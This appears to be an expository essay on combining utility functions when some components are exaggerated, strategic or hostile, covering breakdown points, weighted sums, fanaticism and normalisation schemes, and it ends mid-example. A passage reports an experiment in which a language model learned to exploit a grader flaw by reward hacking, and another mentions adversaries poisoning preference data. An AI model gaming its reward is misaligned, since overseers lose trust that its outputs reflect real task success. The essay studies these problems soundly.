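# Combining utility functions when some of them may be adversarial or manipulative

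## What a corrupted component is and how robustness is measured

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is according to some person, theory or goal. Many decisions involve several utility functions at once. A government answers to citizens who want different things, a person torn between two moral theories may want to respect both, and engineers train AI systems on scores from more than one source. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many procedures for combining utility functions, and much of their work accepts the inputs as given. But some inputs may be mistaken or exaggerated, and others may come from someone who wants to manipulate the result.

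Each utility function in the combination is a component, and its weight is how much it is meant to count. For a moral theory, the weight is the decision-maker's credence (degree of belief) in it. An aggregation rule turns the components and their weights into a choice. A component is honest if it represents values that should count, and corrupted if the values it represents are false, hostile or chosen to steer the result. The harm a corrupted component can do depends heavily on the aggregation rule.

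### Why two utility functions have no common scale

Utility numbers matter most when outcomes are uncertain. The usual advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She values being dry but encumbered at 5, being wet at 0, and being dry and unencumbered at 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three values were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes would keep their order, but taking the umbrella would be worth 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are therefore meaningful,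 because they determine which gambles she would accept.

The zero and the unit carry none. If the walker triples her original numbers and adds 7 to each, the two acts come out at 22 and 19 instead of 5 and 4, and she still takes the umbrella. The same holds for any change of the form

$$U'(o) = a\,U(o) + b, \qquad a > 0,$$

which mathematicians call a positive affine transformation. Temperature behaves in a similar way: Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, and describe the same weather.

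One can convert between two thermometers' scales by dipping both in the same water, but two people's preferences have no such common reference. Each person's numbers record only that person's preferences. Alice's 10 therefore need not equal Bob's 10, just as an A in differential equations need not equal an A in basket weaving, to use the encyclopedia's comparison.

The extent to which components must share a scale depends on how the procedure uses their utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* classifies the possible assumptions by which rescalings leave the information unchanged. If each component can be rescaled with its own multiplier $a$ and added constant $b$, only comparisons within a component are meaningful. Weighing one component's gain against another's loss requires the same $a$ for all components, though each may keep its own $b$. This substantial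 assumption is easier to defend if the numbers measure some objective good than if they measure felt pleasure, which only the person concerned can experience.

The missing scale also allows abuse. If no fact determines how large a component's unit should be, nobody can prove that a component with a large unit is misreporting it.

### Where several components come from

The component utility functions most familiarly come from a group of people, with one component per member, but they may also come from one person's moral uncertainty. Someone might give 70% credence to a theory on which only total welfare matters and 30% to a theory that forbids breaking promises, and still have to decide what to do. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* treats comparing utility across people and comparing moral theories as formally analogous problems, which is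 why a method designed for elections can also be used in a debate about ethics. However, group members can lie about their own preferences, whereas with moral theories any lying must come from the people who formulate them.

Another case arises in AI systems that use a reward function to score an agent's behaviour. Developers can learn this function from demonstrations, ratings, written instructions or a person's past choices. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a woman named Alice who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A system that learns from her words and one that learns from her behaviour will infer different reward functions with equally high confidence.

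### Error, strategy and hostility

Alice's case need not involve bad faith. She may have praised the toast to impress her friends, or she may sincerely want to eat better and give in at weak moments. Either way, at least one learning method rests on a false assumption about her, and its output is an honest error. Such errors are enough to disrupt a standard way of pooling evidence, which uses Bayes' rule to multiply together the likelihoods that the sources assign to each candidate reward function. When the sources flatly disagree, every candidate has a very low likelihood under at least one of them, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect the result to be garbage. They also consider errors that affect only part of a component. Each feature of the world, such as the price or length of a flight, has some chance of carrying the wrong weight, independently in each source, so a component of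 this kind is reliable on most questions and wrong on a few.

A flawed reward can dominate training even when the flaw is accidental. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small language model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another, modelled on a known grader flaw, for any answer below zero. At every weight tried for the second reward, the model eventually gave negative answers nearly 100% of the time, and its reward for correctness fell to 0.02–0.03, compared with 0.31 when it trained on correctness alone. A smaller weight could delay the collapse but did not reliably prevent it.

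Strategic misreporting is different because the component has real interests and states false ones to serve them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies labelers whose comparisons between outputs train an AI system. (Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, first trains a model to predict human judgements and then trains the AI system to score well on it.) A labeler who cares how the finished system behaves may exaggerate a preference to move that behavior closer to what he wants. The paper measures success by the average true utility of all labelers, including the one who misreports.

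Some components are corrupted because the values themselves are hostile or planted. A member of a group may sincerely want another member to suffer, or an attacker may insert a reward function into a system under someone else's name. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their strategic setting from research in which an adversary manipulates some fraction of the training data, for example by reversing the record of which of two answers a person preferred. The goal in that research is to limit the damage the adversary causes, with no attempt to satisfy the adversary.

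The distinction affects which remedies can work. Incentives for honest reporting will help with a strategic labeler, but not with a flawed grader, which has no interests to appeal to, or with a hostile party whose truthful report is itself the concern.

Designers often cannot tell which kind of corruption is present, so they commonly assume the worst case, in which a corrupted component knows the rule and every other report and submits whichever report best serves its aim. This may be too pessimistic for human voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on social choice records the objection that voters usually lack both the information and the computing power to find their best false ballot, and cites a 1989 result by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick that finding it can be computationally intractable under some rules. The objection is weaker against an attacker who has a copy of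 the rule and can try thousands of reports before submitting one.

### What a corrupted component can do

A theory or a grader makes no plans. When one speaks of its "moves", the planner is whoever wrote it or reports on its behalf, or else there is no planner and the phrase stands for the most damaging report that could turn up in its place. The main moves are these:

- It can inflate its scale, for instance by multiplying all its numbers by a thousand, which leaves its preferences untouched and gives them more pull wherever a rule reads the numbers literally.
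- It can misreport its values, say by putting a strong rival of its favourite at the very bottom.
- It can split into copies, so that one theory enters as ten slightly different versions, or one person as ten accounts, each claiming a full share of say.
- It can veto options it dislikes, if the rule gives it that power.
- It can threaten to do something that everyone else would hate unless it gets its way.
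- It can add options to the menu, since under many voting rules the contest between two options depends on how voters rank the others.
- It can steer the agent into situations where its own values dominate the decision, for example by favouring early steps that close off what the other components want.

Several of these moves combine easily. A component that has split into ten copies can have each copy inflate its scale as well.

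### A running example

Suppose five trustees of a charity are choosing among two sensible programmes, A and B, and a plan, X, that would ruin the charity. Each trustee is one component, and all five have equal weight. Four are honest. The fifth, Q, is corrupted and prefers X to A and A to B.

| Component | A | B | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (honest) | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| P2 (honest) | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| P3 (honest) | 6 | 10 | 0 |
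| P4 (honest) | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Total of the four honest components | 32 | 36 | 0 |
| Q (corrupted) | any number | any number | any number |

The numbers describe attitudes to gambles as well as the order of preference. A lottery picks each option with a stated probability. P1 is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of X. P3 is indifferent between getting A for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of X.

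B should win by the honest totals, assuming the four honest trustees use the same unit. If P1 and P2 tripled all their numbers, their preferences would not change, but A would lead B by 72 to 68. The example stipulates a common unit for the honest four so that each rule can be judged against a right answer, but it does not assume that Q uses that unit.

The totals exclude Q's own preferences because the example treats Q as hostile. If Q were instead an honest fifth trustee who valued A more than 4 points above B on the common scale, A would be the right choice. X would still be far behind even if Q sincerely valued it at 10.

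### Forcing a disaster and tipping a close call

Q can harm the four honest trustees in two ways. It can force X, which all four rank last, and they lose all 36 points. Or it can tip the decision from B to A, and they lose 4 points but get an option that two of them prefer. A rule that prevents the first harm but allows the second does reasonably well. Almost any rule that gives a component some say will let it tip some close decisions, since a component that could never change a decision would in effect have no weight.

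The standard measure of protection against the worse harm is the breakdown point, which comes from statistics. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) recounts that Frank Hampel introduced it in 1968 and that David Donoho and Peter Huber later gave a simple version for finite samples. Suppose an adversary can replace $k$ of the $n$ numbers in a sample with any values he likes. The breakdown point is the smallest share $k/n$ that lets him push the estimate as far from its original value as he wants. For example, if the sample is 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8 and he changes 1.8 to 1,800, the mean jumps from about 1.5 to about 601, while the median stays at 1.5. In general, the mean has a breakdown point of $1/n$ and the median has one of about 1/2.

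One half is also the ceiling for any estimate that moves with the data when every number shifts by the same amount. If the adversary copies half of the sample and moves the copies far away, the two clusters look exactly alike, and it is impossible to tell from the numbers which is genuine. For a sample of five, the ceiling is three corrupted values out of five.

The breakdown point needs some adapting before it can be applied to choices. Davies and Gather note that attempts to extend it beyond a few classic statistical problems have not been generally accepted, and that much of its simplicity comes from letting the damage grow without limit. *Deepest Voting* (2021) observes that a vote cannot produce an infinitely bad winner, but still uses the breakdown point to measure how sensitive a voting method is to extreme grades. For a choice among options, the natural substitute for infinite damage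 is an outcome that every honest component ranks last. The breakdown point is then the smallest share of corrupted components that can force such an outcome.

In the running example, that outcome is X, and Q is one of five components. If Q alone can force X, the rule's breakdown point is 1/5. This is the lowest possible value for a group of five, provided an all-honest group would never choose X. If Q alone cannot force X, the breakdown point is higher, and we find it by testing whether two corrupted trustees can force X, then three. The measure does not apply when the honest components share no worst option.

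It also does not measure tipping. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026), which deals with networks of computers that combine rankings, uses a finer measure, the smallest fraction of corrupted votes that shifts the collective ranking by at least a given distance. A short distance corresponds to tipping, and a long one is closer to forcing. According to the paper, computing this measure exactly is probably intractable in the general case.

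A high breakdown point is not enough to make a procedure good. Davies and Gather point out that a procedure that returns the same answer for any data can never break down. A charity that always picked A would be just as safe from Q, but it would also ignore its honest trustees.

### Strategyproofness and veto

A rule is strategyproof if no component can get a result it prefers by misreporting its values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's social choice article shows that the Borda count is not strategyproof. In its example, fifteen voters rank four options, and each ballot gives 4 points to the first choice, 3 to the second, 2 to the third and 1 to the fourth. With truthful ballots, option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One voter, whose true order is y, x, z, w, reports x, y, w, z instead. That gives x one more point and z one fewer, so x wins by 52 to 51, and the voter prefers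 x to z.

A voting theorem from the 1970s shows that most of the methods one would want to use cannot be strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore also define a weaker version of strategyproofness, in which misreporting can benefit the misreporter by at most a small amount ε.

Even in its strict form, strategyproofness removes the incentive to misreport but does not limit the damage a corrupted component can do. A dictatorship is strategyproof, because the dictator gets his way by telling the truth and nobody else's report matters. If Q is the dictator, the charity gets X. The definition also covers only misreports by a single component, whereas corrupted components may work together. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) seeks something closer to a breakdown guarantee, in which even a large group of colluding voters cannot change the outcome by much.

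A veto lets one component block an option whatever the others report. Any one of the four honest trustees could use a veto to stop X. But if honest and corrupted components can't be distinguished, the rule has to give Q a veto too, and Q can use it to block B.

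## Adding up utilities, and the component that exaggerates

The simplest way to combine utility functions is to multiply each by its weight and add the results. If component $i$ has weight $w_i$ and gives option $o$ the utility $u_i(o)$, the option's total is

$$W(o) = w_1u_1(o) + w_2u_2(o) + \dots + w_nu_n(o),$$

and the rule picks the option with the highest total. The charity's five trustees have equal weights, so adding up each column of their table gives the same ranking.

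When the components are moral theories, philosophers call this rule maximising expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness is how good a choice it is according to a given theory. The rule treats uncertainty about ethics the same way expected utility theory treats uncertainty about the weather. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend it whenever the calculation is possible, and note that many writers already treat it as the default.

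Adding up utilities is appealing largely because it responds to stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is on a par with cannibalism, who only slightly prefers the taste of meat. If eating meat scores 1 point on the first view and −1,000 on the second, its weighted total is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −399.4. Refraining scores 0, so she should refrain. A rival rule, My Favourite Theory, follows whichever theory has the highest credence, so it would let her eat the meat however bad that was according to the other theory.

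### Harsanyi's argument for addition

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in a 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Economists had by then largely given up the older idea of social welfare as a sum of utilities that one could measure and compare by intuition. Harsanyi recovered the sum from premises about choice under uncertainty. He assumed that each person's ranking of uncertain prospects obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, that the group's ranking obeys them too, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. It follows, in the notation of Mongin (1994), that the group's utility must have the form

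$$u = \sum_i a_i u_i + b.$$

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like bananas best and coconuts least. Give each person a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut, and let the group's value $V$ be 0 when both get coconuts. Now compare two ways of using a fair coin:

- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts.
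- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent, so the group must be indifferent as well. Taking expected values on each side and doubling them gives

$$V(\text{apple, strawberry}) = V(\text{apple, coconut}) + V(\text{coconut, strawberry}).$$

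In the first term on the right, Bob has a coconut for certain, so the value is a constant times Ann's utility for an apple. Likewise, the second term is a constant times Bob's utility for a strawberry. The group's value is therefore a weighted sum of the two utilities.

The theorem implies that a group which obeys expected utility theory but doesn't use a weighted sum will sometimes choose against the wishes of all its members. Suppose a group of two values each outcome by the utility of its worse-off member. It can give each member 4 points for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Both members prefer the coin, which is worth 5 points to each of them in expectation. The group values each result of the toss at 0, so it picks the certain 4. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses the theorem to argue that an AI system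 meant to serve everyone's preferences should maximise a weighted sum of them.

One can still reject a premise. A commenter on the post imagines two agents, one that wants the universe turned into paperclips and one that wants it turned into staples. Tossing a coin between them looks fairer than giving either agent everything, but a weighted sum can never rank a coin toss above both of its results. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite critics who accept the unanimity premise when outcomes are certain but reject it when they are risky.

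The theorem leaves the constants $a_i$ open, which is an important gap if one wants protection against a corrupted component. In Harsanyi's 1955 version they need not even be positive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make every constant positive by using a stronger unanimity premise, on which a prospect that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better overall. They can also put everyone on one scale by adding a principle of impartiality, which says that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being. But that principle applies only if one can compare different people's well-being, and a person who misreports his utilities distorts the information needed for that comparison.

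### How one report can win

If Q, the corrupted trustee, reports 0 for A, 0 for B and 37 for X, the totals are 32, 36 and 37, and the charity adopts X, the plan that ruins it. Any report above 36 for X has the same effect.

Q can change the outcome even without misstating his preferences. Suppose he sincerely puts X at 10, A at 5 and B at 0. Adding these numbers to the honest totals gives A 37, B 36 and X 10, so A wins. If he multiplies his numbers by 7, he reports 70 for X, 35 for A and 0 for B. The totals become 67 for A, 36 for B and 70 for X, so X wins. Since rescaling leaves his preferences unchanged, nobody can detect the exaggeration by comparing his choices with his report.

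The general condition compares Q's weighted stakes with the honest margin. Let $s$ be the gap Q reports between X and B, and let $M$ be the honest components' weighted lead for B over X:

$$M = \sum_{i\ \text{honest}} w_i\,[u_i(B) - u_i(X)].$$

Then X beats B whenever

$$w_Q\, s > M.$$

X must also beat A, which follows here if Q reports no more for A than for B. With weights of 1/5, $M$ is 36/5 = 7.2, so $s$ must exceed 36. Only the gap counts, so Q could equally report 0 for X and −37 for both A and B, exaggerating how bad A and B are instead of how good X is.

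Reducing Q's weight only raises the number he has to report. If he has a weight of one in a thousand and the honest four share the rest equally, $M$ is 8.991 and he needs a gap of more than 8,991. At one in a million, he needs a gap of just under nine million. In the discussion of the forum post on Harsanyi's theorem, its author suggests dealing with a "utility monster", a being that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else, by multiplying its utility function by a small coefficient. This works if the monster's utilities don't change in response, but a component that knows its coefficient can cancel it by dividing its reported utilities by that coefficient.

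The breakdown point is therefore 1/5 for the charity and $1/n$ for $n$ equal trustees. It is zero when measured by weight instead of headcount, because any positive weight is enough when reports have no upper limit.

A smaller reported gap is enough to tip a close decision. B leads A by 4 points among the honest trustees, so Q can put A ahead by reporting a gap of more than 4 points in A's favour.

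### Fanaticism without an adversary

A component of tiny weight can dominate the sum even when nobody has exaggerated. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate it with a woman named Heiyau. She is almost sure that insects are not sentient, but she has read that about $10^{19}$ of them are alive. Her credence that they can suffer is small but still large compared with the ratio of humans to insects, so she devotes almost all her time, money and energy to relieving insect suffering, a project she is nearly certain is worthless.

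Suppose her credence is one in a million. The expected number of sentient insects is then $10^{-6} \times 10^{19} = 10^{13}$, more than a thousand for every human being. If a sentient insect's suffering matters as much as a person's, and her efforts would help a similar fraction of either population, insects come first by a wide margin. Even if an insect matters only a thousandth as much, the two causes are roughly level. (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that insects outnumber humans or chickens by 11 to 12 orders of magnitude. With about eight billion people alive, the figure for humans is closer to nine, but that is still far more than the argument needs.)

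They call Heiyau's behaviour arguably inappropriate but leave open whether fanaticism is a fault. Sometimes a small credence should have a large effect. A person who is almost certain that only consequences matter may still be right to hesitate to kill one person for a slightly greater good, because other moral theories condemn the killing so strongly. It's hard to find a principle that allows her hesitation and forbids Heiyau's project, since both come from multiplying a low credence by high stakes.

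### When someone chooses the stakes in order to win

Nobody chose the number of insects to get Heiyau's money. Entomologists can check it, and it would be the same if she were more sceptical about insect minds. If her credence had been one in a trillion, the expected number of sentient insects would have been only ten million, and she could have gone back to helping people. When the stakes don't depend on the weights, a low enough weight stops them from deciding the outcome.

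Q, by contrast, can choose his stakes. In the worst case he works out $M/w_Q$ and claims slightly more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention a case with the same structure, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's mugging". A mugger without a weapon persuades his victim to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward, and can raise the promise to outweigh whatever doubt the victim expresses. Some defenders of maximising expected choiceworthiness reply that the problem of fanaticism also arises for ordinary risk, so any solution found there will carry over. That seems fair for the insects. But ordinary risks don't get larger in response to someone's doubts about them, and a solution that relies on this will fail against Q.

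A natural defence is to treat a huge claim as evidence against the component that makes it, and to lower that component's weight as the claim grows. If the weight is $c/s$ for some constant $c$, the product $w_Q s$ is always $c$, and Q cannot win as long as $c$ is below the honest margin. But if the weight falls only as $1/\sqrt{s}$, the product still grows without limit, and Q wins with a large enough claim. To be safe, the rule has to cap how much any component can add to the total. It also has to discount an honest component with high stakes in the same way, unless there is independent evidence for its claim, as there is for the number of insects.

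### Capping the reports

One can impose the cap directly by requiring every trustee to score each option between 0 and 10. Q can then add at most 10 points to X, which loses to B by 36 to 10. Two corrupted trustees can give X 20 points, but the three remaining honest trustees give at least 26 to either A or B, no matter which honest trustee was replaced. Three corrupted trustees can make X win by giving it 30 points, because the two honest trustees can give any option at most 20. The cap therefore raises the breakdown point from 1/5 to 3/5.

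How much protection a cap gives depends on how closely it fits the honest stakes. Suppose reports can range over $R$ points and the honest components on average put their joint favourite $m$ points above X. Then $k$ corrupted components out of $n$ force X when $kR > (n-k)m$, which means that their share must exceed

$$\frac{k}{n} > \frac{m}{R+m}.$$

If the honest components use the whole range, $m = R$ and the corrupted ones need more than half the seats. If $m$ is a tenth of $R$, the corrupted components need just over one seat in eleven. With a cap of 100 points and the honest trustees' scores unchanged, Q alone could force X. Normalisation is the task of choosing a range that suits every component.

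The cap does not stop two of Q's other moves. He can make A win by 42 to 36 by reporting 10 for A and 0 for B. He can also bring in three accomplices under false names, each with a full vote, which gives X 40 points against 36 for B. Splitting one voter into several gains nothing when the weights are credences that a decision-maker divides among theories, because two versions of a theory share the credence that one version had.

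A cap limits true claims as well as false ones. Suppose P1 really has 30 points at stake on A instead of 10. The honest totals are then 52 for A and 36 for B, so A is the right choice. Under the cap, P1 can report only 10, so the totals go back to 32 and 36 and the charity picks B, which is 16 points worse.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

A result from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation shows that some form of this drawback is unavoidable in choices between gambles. The published version, *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), begins with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the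 chance by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of living at all.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of the value of uncertain prospects must have at least one of these properties:

- It is reckless: for any finite payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however tiny, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better than the first payoff for certain.
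- It is timid: however strictly one defines a slight drop in probability, there is some payoff and some slight drop for which no finite increase in the payoff makes the less likely prospect better.
- It is non-transitive: one prospect can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

The proof has the same structure as the devil's trades. It starts with a guaranteed payoff. If the theory isn't timid, some larger payoff will always make up for a slight drop in probability, so a chain of gambles, each better than the last, can reduce the probability of winning to any level above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than the guaranteed payoff, so the theory is reckless.

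In a working paper with the same title, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) wrote that timid theories "recommend" passing up great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Beckstead and Thomas (2021) changed this to "permit", and the published article keeps the change. The weaker verb fits the definition, which requires only that the safer prospect be no worse, so a theory that ranks the two prospects as equally good is still timid.

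A ranking of gambles by expected value is timid if the value of payoffs has an upper bound, and reckless if it doesn't. A group that caps its reports is therefore timid. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity has odd results even when no probability is small. Suppose the value of $10^{10}$ years of happy life is already close to the upper bound. Then a coin toss between $10^{10}$ happy years and an hour of misery can be better than one between $10^{80}$ happy years and an hour and one second of misery, because the extra second counts for more than all the extra years. Timid rankings can also depend on how well things went in distant galaxies long ago, since that affects how close the world is to the bound.

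These are serious problems for a theory of what is valuable, but they matter less for a committee that only wants a safe way to pool reports, because few committees face such choices.

Every component has to be bounded, including those that look harmless. Beckstead and Thomas apply Harsanyi's theorem to someone who is unsure which theory of value is correct. If she and every theory rank gambles by expected utility, and she follows the theories whenever they agree, her utility function is a weighted sum of theirs with positive weights. One unbounded term then makes the whole sum unbounded, so any credence in a reckless theory makes her reckless, unless other theories happen to cancel it out. The breakdown point is again zero, though this time there is no false report.

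### Giving outlandish components no weight

Another reply to fanaticism is that a reasonable person may give zero credence to sufficiently outlandish possibilities. This stops Pascal's mugger, but it also means that no later evidence can count in the mugger's favour, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior credence and so leaves a prior of zero unchanged.

A less drastic version ignores every probability below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas object that the result then depends on how finely one divides up the possibilities. A 1/2 probability of ten years of happy life is well above any plausible threshold, but the probability of each exact way those years could go may be far below it. The same problem arises with moral theories. A theory with 10% credence might have a thousand variants with 0.01% each, and a threshold of 0.1% would exclude all of them.

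Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring the best and worst extremes of a prospect instead, except to break ties. Trimmed averages apply a similar idea to the scores that components report. Ignoring the extremes avoids the problem of division but leaves a sharp cutoff. With a threshold of 0.00001, a bet with a 0.000011 chance of paying off can outweigh any certain good if its payoff is large enough, though it hardly seems wiser than a bet just below the threshold.

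Thresholds don't help the charity. Q has a weight of 1/5, the same as every honest trustee, so discarding low-weight components won't remove him.

### Accepting fanaticism

Some philosophers accept fanaticism because they think the alternatives are worse. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that fanaticism prevails once we account for moral uncertainty. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies to several recent arguments for fanaticism, including the argument from a chain of small trades, and defends the more moderate common-sense view.

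Fanaticism also gets worse when infinite payoffs are possible. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak assumptions, a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite payoff. They describe a future society that is nearly certain infinite payoffs are impossible. It could either build an excellent finite utopia or keep looking for a way to achieve an infinite payoff. If it were obsessed with infinity, it would probably spend almost everything on the search and might never stop.

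They also consider the possibility that, in our present situation, what is best for infinite payoffs largely coincides with what is best for finite ones, since both depend on civilisation surviving and flourishing. A person might then accept fanaticism and act much as before. This reassurance fails once a corrupted component can decide which option the enormous payoff belongs to, because Q will attach it to X. If another trustee responds by claiming an infinite payoff for B, the sum is infinite for both options and no longer ranks them.

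*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) argues instead that people may set formal decision theory aside when it leads to paradox or bad results, since they managed without it for most of history. The trustees could add up their scores in ordinary cases and ignore the total whenever someone reports an absurd number. That would catch a claim of nine million, but it might well miss Q's 37, which is less than four times the highest score any honest trustee gave.

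## Putting all components on one scale before adding

The cap of 0 to 10 protected the charity because the honest trustees happened to use all of it. Normalisation instead fits the limit to each component, by dividing the component's numbers by a measure of their spread before adding. Multiplying all of a component's numbers by a thousand also multiplies their spread by a thousand, so it gives the component no extra influence on the total.

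### Three measures of spread

Suppose component $i$ gives option $o$ the utility $u_i(o)$, and its average over the $m$ options is $\mu_i$. Its scaled utility is $u_i(o)/d_i$, and the methods differ in the divisor $d_i$:

- Range scaling uses the gap between the best and worst options, $d_i = \max u_i - \min u_i$.
- Variance scaling uses the standard deviation, $d_i = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{m}\sum_o (u_i(o)-\mu_i)^2}$, so that every component ends up with a variance of 1.
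- Mean-max scaling uses the gap between the best option and the average one, $d_i = \max u_i - \mu_i$.

For P1, whose numbers are 10, 8 and 0, the divisors are 10, 4.32 and 4. For P3, whose numbers are 6, 10 and 0, they are 10, 4.11 and 4.67. A component that gives every option the same number has a divisor of zero, but the rule can leave it out because it would not affect the choice.

The four honest trustees then produce these totals. The last column gives the largest gap that Q can open between any two options.

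| Scaling | A | B | X | B's lead over A | Q's largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Variance | 7.55 | 8.57 | 0 | 1.02 | 2.45 |
| Mean-max | 7.57 | 8.29 | 0 | 0.71 | 3 |

Under range scaling, Q can report 1 for A and 0 for both B and X, and A then beats B by 4.2 to 3.6, but X can never get more than 1 point. Under variance scaling, he can shift the gap between A and B by up to 2.45, which is more than B's lead of 1.02, but X trails B by about 8.6. So one corrupted trustee can tip the close choice between A and B but cannot force X. He may not even have to lie, because the sincere values that made A win under plain addition (10 for X, 5 for A and 0 for B) also make A win on all three scales.

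Two corrupted trustees also fail to force X under range or variance scaling. With variance scaling, they can raise X by at most 4.9 points relative to another option, while the three honest trustees put B more than 6 points ahead of X. Three corrupted trustees can force X, so the breakdown point is 3/5, as it was with the cap.

Like the cap, scaling removes real differences in stakes along with false ones. If the true stakes for P1 and P2 were three times their numbers, A would be the right choice, but all three methods would still pick B.

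### The argument for equal say

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, argues for variance scaling from a principle of equal say, on which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the agent's decisions. One might object that some theories have higher stakes than others, and that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. The three philosophers disagree about whether equal say reveals how theories really compare, but they think it a promising guide for someone who wants to avoid fanaticism or who believes there is no fact about how theories compare.

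Their case against range scaling involves Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Her utilitarianism is bounded, so nothing is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. The absolutist theory divides all acts into two groups, so every lie spans its whole range. Range scaling therefore makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as the move from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony is on utilitarianism. Even if her credence in the absolutist theory were one in a hundred million, the lie would count as heavily as about 200 lives, and she would have to tell the murderer the truth.

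They make equal say precise in two ways. The first is geometric. P1's three numbers are the coordinates of a point, (10, 8, 0). A component that scored every option the same would have no influence, so one can measure P1's influence by the distance to the nearest such point. That point is (6, 6, 6), and the distance is

$$\sqrt{4^2 + 2^2 + 6^2} \approx 7.48,$$

which is $\sqrt{3}$ times P1's standard deviation. Since all trustees score the same three options, giving them equal distances means giving them equal standard deviations. The conclusion depends on using ordinary straight-line distance, however. If distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, the nearest point is (5, 5, 5), the distance is half of P1's range, and the same argument supports range scaling. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer ordinary distance because it treats all directions alike, and they do not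 rest their case on this argument alone.

The second argument comes from the theory of voting power. It measures how much an agent's decisions improve, by a theory's own standard, when the agent gives that theory a tiny amount of additional credence. If nothing is known about the other components, the chance that this switches the decision from one option to another is proportional to the gap between their utilities under the theory. The benefit of the switch equals the same gap, so the expected benefit is proportional to the gap squared. Averaging the squared gaps over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance. Counting only the chance of switching would mean averaging the unsquared gaps, which gives a different scale.

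The same reasoning explains researcher Stuart Armstrong's claim, in the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, that variance scaling in some sense resists lying when a component does not know the others. Let $u$ be a component's true utility and $v$ its report. Its expected benefit is proportional to the sum of (gap in $v$) × (gap in $u$) over all pairs of options. With the variance of $v$ fixed, that sum is largest when $v$ has the same shape as $u$, so a component that does not know the others does best by telling the truth. Q, however, knows that the contest is between A and B, so he puts all his variance on those two options. Armstrong notes that under all of these scales a component can sometimes gain by lying.

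### The component that is content with almost everything

Armstrong favours mean-max scaling. The average is what a component could expect if the agent picked at random, and the maximum is what it would get if the agent served it alone. The divisor is the difference between the two, so it measures how much a component could gain from a dedicated agent. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* also describes the divisor as the most utility that an agent ignorant of its own utility function would give up to learn it.

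A toy model by Armstrong shows the effect. In a population of 100 people, $n$ are smiling. One component assigns $2n - 100$, so every smile adds value. The other is at its maximum when no more than 94 people smile and subtracts 2 for each additional smile, to penalize creepy levels of smiling. The first component's maximum is 100 and its average is 0, so its divisor is 100. The second is at its maximum in 95 of the 101 possible worlds. Its average is only 42/101 below that maximum, so its divisor is about 0.42.

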